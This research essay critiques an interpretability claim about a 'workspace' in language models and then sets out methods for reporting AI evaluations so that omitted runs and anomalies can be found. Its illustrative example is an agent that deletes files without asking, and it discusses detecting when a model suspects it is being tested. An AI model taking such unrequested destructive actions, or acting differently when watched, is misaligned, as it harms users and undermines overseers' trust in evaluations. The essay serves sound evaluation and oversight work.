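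Tokens that an English speaker might discard as unreadable noise may also be interesting. In Qwen, the reviewer's team noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When they steered the model away from these tokens, it tended to miss the pun and discuss nutrition. The review describes the finding as preliminary. It rests on two prompts per category, with hand-picked examples, and deleting the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect.

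Even a meaningful readout can be a false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues built a score from the words "fictional" and "simulation" to detect when Opus 4.6 suspects a test. They compared it with natural language autoencoders, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 77 per cent of the flagged positions would also pick out about 23 per cent of the others, giving roughly 150 correct hits and more than 21,000 false ones. The autoencoders can be wrong too, but a single "fictional" in a readout is weak evidence that the model suspects a test.

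### Whether the claim can fail

Hoel's main objection would apply even if every model had a neat map. He argues that the lens measures reportability, since it works backwards from what the model might say. If a theory says that a system is conscious of whatever it can report, and researchers also use the system's reports to judge what it is conscious of, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source and can never disagree. Hoel calls this "strict dependency" and concludes that such a theory is unfalsifiable and trivial. He adds that the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, and Gurnee and colleagues accept this point.

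This is a strong argument against using the paper as evidence that Claude is conscious. It also weakens the first row of the earlier table. Researchers who choose directions because those directions affect a model's words should expect them to affect its reports too, and Gurnee and colleagues say so.

The argument works less well against the other parts of the claim, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that routine tasks will survive a swap. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read passages with lines of a fixed width. When asked how many characters were in a line, it answered 46, and a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When it continued the text instead, the same swap didn't affect where it broke the lines. The pattern held across 11 passages.

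Hoel anticipates this argument and replies that reasoning and generalisation naturally go along with reportability. Gurnee and colleagues also compare one of their results to "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory predicts when information enters the workspace. They blended the input for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. Before layer 38, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. After it, they flipped abruptly from one country to the other. Hoel says this shows only that the model settles on an interpretation. Both descriptions fit the result, but the main measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is useful evidence that something changes near layer 38.

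### The replication on Qwen

Parts of the claim failed, which is the best evidence that it is falsifiable. The reviewer's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They had to write new test questions because the original ones suited a stronger model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
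| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which the reviewer still counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the unspoken step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The reviewer concludes that the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. The table gives weaker support than that summary suggests, because none of the experiments the reviewer had found especially convincing in Anthropic's paper (multi-step facts, poetry and arithmetic) clearly worked on Qwen.

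The two-step questions matter most, because they have a simpler explanation than two-step reasoning. When a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the word "champagne" could activate general associations with France, the question could activate the idea of a capital, and the two together could produce "Paris". Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, even though the model had not worked out "France" as an intermediate step.

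Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model works out the step first. On Qwen, the simpler explanation fits. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy, and thinks the other failures may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has tested them yet.

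### Where the claims stand

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The lens can reveal concepts that a model is using but hasn't said | Survives, with support from Claude models and Qwen |
| Unspoken reasoning goes through these concepts | Well supported in Claude, weakened as a claim about language models in general |
| Layers divide sharply into three regions | Weakened, with one clear example and less tidy maps elsewhere |
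| Routine tasks bypass the J-space, and many parts of the model read from it | Supported by Anthropic's experiments, but not among those repeated on Qwen |
| The early layers contain no workspace | Untested, because the lens may be unable to read them |
| The J-space resembles the brain's global workspace | Depends on which features of the brain's workspace are essential |

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to the brain is partial. In the brain, the workspace relies on signals that loop back to earlier areas, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction. They also have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. Publishing any outputs the paper left out could not settle whether these differences disqualify the comparison.

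The claim about reasoning is easier to test, and outsiders can do it. The reviewer's team built a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger open model, from four prompts in about an hour on eight high-end chips. A fair test would use two-step questions that the model can answer but whose unspoken step and answer are not closely related, unlike France and Paris. If swapping the answer still worked at least as well at every layer, easy questions could no longer explain the result.

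## Reporting results so that omissions can be found

Gurnee and colleagues could have filled some of the gaps in the global workspace paper with one sentence each, for example by saying in how many models they had mapped the layers, or how many test items they had tried before keeping 63. Researchers can easily supply such numbers if they plan before the first run to record them as they work, but may struggle to reconstruct them months later.

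### Before the first run

To test the interpretation that the agent asks before it deletes files, the researchers first write down which outputs would count against it and how many would lead them to withdraw or narrow it. A stranger should be able to apply these criteria without their help. The preregistration for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, also ties results that would falsify its claims to commitments about the abstract. This is useful because researchers can most easily play down a disappointing result in the abstract.

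The plan should then set the rules for leaving runs out. It might define a crashed run as one where the software stopped before the agent's last message, and an incoherent run as one that a judge model scores at 50 or less out of 100. It should also specify whether the researchers will replace crashed runs and how many runs they will do in total. Otherwise they could stop as soon as the rate looks good.

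If the software accepts random seeds, the researchers can commit to seeds 1 to 500 and run every one. Many commercial models don't give users full control over randomness, so for those the researchers can fix the number of runs and count every run they start.

### Publishing a commitment

A plan kept only on the researchers' own computer is little use to readers, because the researchers could have rewritten it after seeing the results. The simplest remedy is to deposit the plan with a public registry that records the date. *Frontier Lag* did this with its protocol and exclusion criteria, and it lists where the study departed from the plan. It reports that the registry's time stamp is earlier than the preprint, but readers would also want to know that the plan is older than the results.

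If a plan has to stay secret during the study, perhaps because it describes the test tasks, researchers can publish a cryptographic hash of it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

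The researchers post the plan's SHA-256 hash before the first run, in a place that records the date and that they can't edit. After the study they release the plan, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the posted hash. If the two match, the plan hasn't changed since the hash was posted. The plan file should also include a long random number. Without one, an outsider could guess a short plan by hashing likely versions until one matched.

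A matching hash proves only that the file existed by a certain date. It doesn't show that the plan was sensible, that the researchers followed it, that they hadn't already done the runs in secret, or that they made only one plan. A team could publish 32 hashes, one for each combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions, and later reveal only the plan that turned out right, so that they appear to have predicted all five results. Teams should post all their hashes in one public place, under their own name, so that readers can see how many plans they never revealed.

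### From runs started to runs shown

*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, comes with a long checklist for evaluators that covers full logs (including model versions, failures and retries) and a dated reason for each departure from the plan. The logging software should number each run when it starts, so that a crash leaves a gap or an incomplete record. It can also store the hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that if someone deletes run 213, the hash stored in run 214 no longer matches the entry before it. The researchers could hide the deletion by recalculating every later hash, unless an outsider already has a copy of the latest one. Runs made outside the logging software still won't appear in the log.

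Researchers can use the log to produce a flow count, which accounts for every run between the start of the study and the published examples. Medical reviewers do the same for the papers they consider. Reuel and colleagues give a good example in their review of advice on AI evaluation. They found 748 candidate papers, kept 103 after checking titles and abstracts, removed 48 for stated reasons and then 3 duplicates, and ended with 52. They also disclose that they excluded one paper because they couldn't read the language, although their preregistered plan had no such rule.

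A flow count can also reveal mistakes. For a different part of the project, Reuel and colleagues describe combining lists of 518 and 37 benchmarks and merging 15 pairs of duplicates. That should leave 540, but they report 635. They may have added the other 95 to the database after writing the paragraph. Readers could not have noticed the discrepancy from the final total alone.

The following invented count is for 500 runs of the file-deleting agent. The researchers have also gone back and labelled the excluded runs.

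| Stage | Runs | Runs in which the agent deleted files without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 70 |
| Excluded: crashed | 30 | 12 |
| Excluded: refused the task | 45 | 0 |
| Excluded: incoherent | 25 | 18 |
| Scored | 400 | 40 |
| Shown in the report | 6 | 0 |

The agent deleted files without asking in 10 per cent of the scored runs and 14 per cent of all runs. Excluding only the refusals, on the grounds that the agent never began the task, gives a rate of about 15 per cent. Researchers should report the rates with and without the excluded runs side by side, and state which one is the headline figure.

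In this example the exclusion rules make the agent look safer, even though the researchers fixed them in advance and none concerns deletion. The agent deleted files without asking in 30 of the 100 excluded runs, three times the rate in the scored runs. Even if the researchers hadn't labelled the excluded runs, a reader could work out from the number of runs at each stage that the overall rate was between 8 per cent (40 of 500) and 28 per cent (140 of 500).

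Interpretability researchers can count features, layers and prompts in the same way. For the deception feature, they might report that the dictionaries contained 400,000 features, that they inspected 50 of them, and that they wrote about one.

### Showing and explaining the anomalies

The six runs in the report illustrate the agent's behaviour, and the researchers may choose them for clarity. They should also print a random sample of runs, either beside these six or in an appendix. A random sample of 20 from all 500 runs would include about three unrequested deletions on average, and would miss all 70 only about 5 per cent of the time. The sample should come from the runs started, because a sample of the scored runs would leave out any that had been excluded.

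Researchers could still cheat by redrawing the sample until they got a clean one, which would take a little over 20 attempts on average. To rule this out, they can name a national lottery draw and the sampling method in their plan, publish a hash of the finished log just before that draw, and use the result as the random seed.

Researchers should then describe the anomalies themselves. For the 70 deletions, they should sort them into groups, give the size of each group, and print at least one complete transcript from each. If the disk was nearly full in 31 of the runs, they can say they suspect the agent was trying to free up space but haven't tested this. If they think a scorer made a mistake, they should say how they checked and whether they also rechecked runs that it had passed. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues also has a place for unresolved disagreements, so two co-authors who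 can't agree on whether a deletion counts as an anomaly can both explain their view.

### Constraints beforehand or detection afterwards

Hinns and colleagues, who studied cherry-picking in explanations of automated decisions, also prefer constraints set in advance. In their experiments, cherry-picking was easily mistaken for ordinary variation, and rerunning a stated procedure can't reveal what else a provider tried.

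Their recommendations differ by role. Developers of explanation software should give users full control of its seeds. Companies that provide explanations should disclose every setting and seed, and the computing budget. They should state the budget as a number of search steps where possible, because a fast machine completes more steps in a minute than a slow one. If some randomness is unavoidable, a policy should require either a list of seeds chosen in advance or results combined from several seeds. Auditors should rerun the procedure and test how much the seeds matter. Regulators should agree on standards for each field, such as banking, that cover the models, the methods and the criteria for choosing among explanations.

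Most of this advice would also suit AI evaluations, though evaluators will find it harder to agree on common standards when they keep having to invent tasks for new models. Someone still has to check that researchers kept to their constraints, but checking a log against a promise to run seeds 1 to 500 is much easier than judging whether an unexplained choice of seeds was innocent.

### What existing formats record

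Few published results come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel and colleagues) covers 101,955 results from 635 benchmarks. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7 per cent complete, equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields in the paper's scheme. This figure describes benchmarks, not individual results, and may understate how much documentation exists. The software had descriptive cards for only 211 of the benchmarks, so some of the missing information may be in papers it hadn't processed.

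No benchmark had an entry in the field for a preregistration link. In the funding appeal *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, the developer of a tool for publishing verifiable commitments concludes that adoption of such checks is "close to zero". The developer has a financial interest in saying so and cites the same empty field as evidence.

Researchers may also be getting more advice about disclosure than about record-keeping. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 papers in their review, and 44 per cent of them concerned reporting and transparency. Logging falls under two smaller categories, reproducibility and operations (12 per cent) and instrumentation (2 per cent).

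*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format with a confusingly similar name. The card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the benchmark scores with the metric and prompting method for each. It also has sections for safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes. The paper includes example cards filled in from published information. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, has "N.A" as the metric for 6 of 11 capability benchmarks, and no safety results or outside assessments. These blanks show readers what to ask for. But the card has no field for runs that the developer started and didn't count, so a score based on 400 runs out of 500 would leave no blank.

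| Step | Reuel and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that would count against the claim | Checklist covers hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules set in advance | Missing |
| Exclusion rules and seeds | Checklist covers refusals, malformed outputs and seeds, but the software's reproducibility score ignores seeds | Missing |
| Time-stamped commitment | Field for a preregistration link, empty for every benchmark; checklist mentions hashes | Missing |
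| Log of every run | Checklist covers full logs; data format has fields for a results file, its hash and its number of rows | Footnotes can link to code |
| Flow count | No dedicated field for runs started or excluded | Missing |
| Random sample | Checklist suggests representative samples if full release is impossible | Missing |
| Description of anomalies | Checklist covers patterns of failure | Missing, but outsiders would have a procedure for challenging claims |

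The checklist covers much more than the software collects. Reuel and colleagues deliberately limited what the software collects because they expected evaluators to ignore a system with dozens of extra fields to fill in. They leave commitments made before a run to outside registries. Even so, reporting the number of runs started and the number scored beside each score would take little effort. Counting the rows in a results file isn't enough, because a file with 400 rows looks the same whether the researchers started 400 runs or 500.

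The procedure for challenging claims is the part of Dhar and colleagues' proposal most useful for finding omissions. A developer would name a team to answer complaints, so critics who found an anomaly would know where to report it. The developer would also publish the team's deadlines and criteria, and correct the report or run further tests if a complaint proved right.

A completed card can still give false reassurance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues warn in *PREP-Eval* (2026) that Eval Factsheets, another such format, can "wash questionable practices a posteriori". They propose a protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, plan it and then preregister the plan before going further. They also complain that the largest developers disclose very little in recent reports about whether they tested a model on other benchmarks that they left out.

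### The costs of disclosure

Researchers exploring a model can't fix every choice in advance, and a strict plan might stop them from following up the most interesting output. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar problem in predictive modeling, where committing early to one type of model can be needlessly restrictive. The post proposes a two-part preregistration, with the first part limited to questions that researchers can answer before they look for correlations in the data. Carro and colleagues describe their plans as "not carved in stone" and let evaluators return to an earlier stage or begin a new cycle, as long as they record and justify the changes.

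A team that can afford 600 runs could use 100 to explore, then register a plan and apply it to the other 500, reporting a separate flow count for each set. A team without money for a second set can still publish what it found and call it exploratory. The only drawback is that the claim will sound less impressive.

Transcripts can also contain personal data, working cyberattacks or instructions for making a pathogen. Evaluators can still describe much of how they ran such tests. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities.

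A developer can make the transcripts checkable by giving outside reviewers confidential access to the logs. The developer publishes the flow count and a hash of the log. The reviewers check that the log they receive matches the hash, recount the runs, and read a random sample they draw themselves. They then publish the number and type of anomalies without reproducing dangerous text. Readers have to trust the reviewers, so the developer shouldn't be able to veto their counts, even if it can block some of their other conclusions, as OpenAI could when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

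Published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well by remembering the answers. Transcripts make this worse because they often include both the task and a solution. Evaluators can publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest private until they retire the test, with a published hash to show that the private tasks haven't changed. They can also put a canary, a unique string, in each file to help developers filter it out of training data. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the file. Filtering works only if developers do it, so sharing tasks privately with outside reviewers is again safer than publishing them if the tasks must remain usable.

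Finally, an anomaly can be hard to find even in a complete release. If each of the 500 transcripts is 10,000 words long, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to read them all. Researchers should therefore publish an index that lists every run with its label and the reason for any exclusion, with the anomalies at the top. A reviewer can check the index by reading a sample. If she reads 60 random transcripts from the 430 runs with no anomaly listed and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the researchers mislabelled fewer than 5 per cent of those runs.
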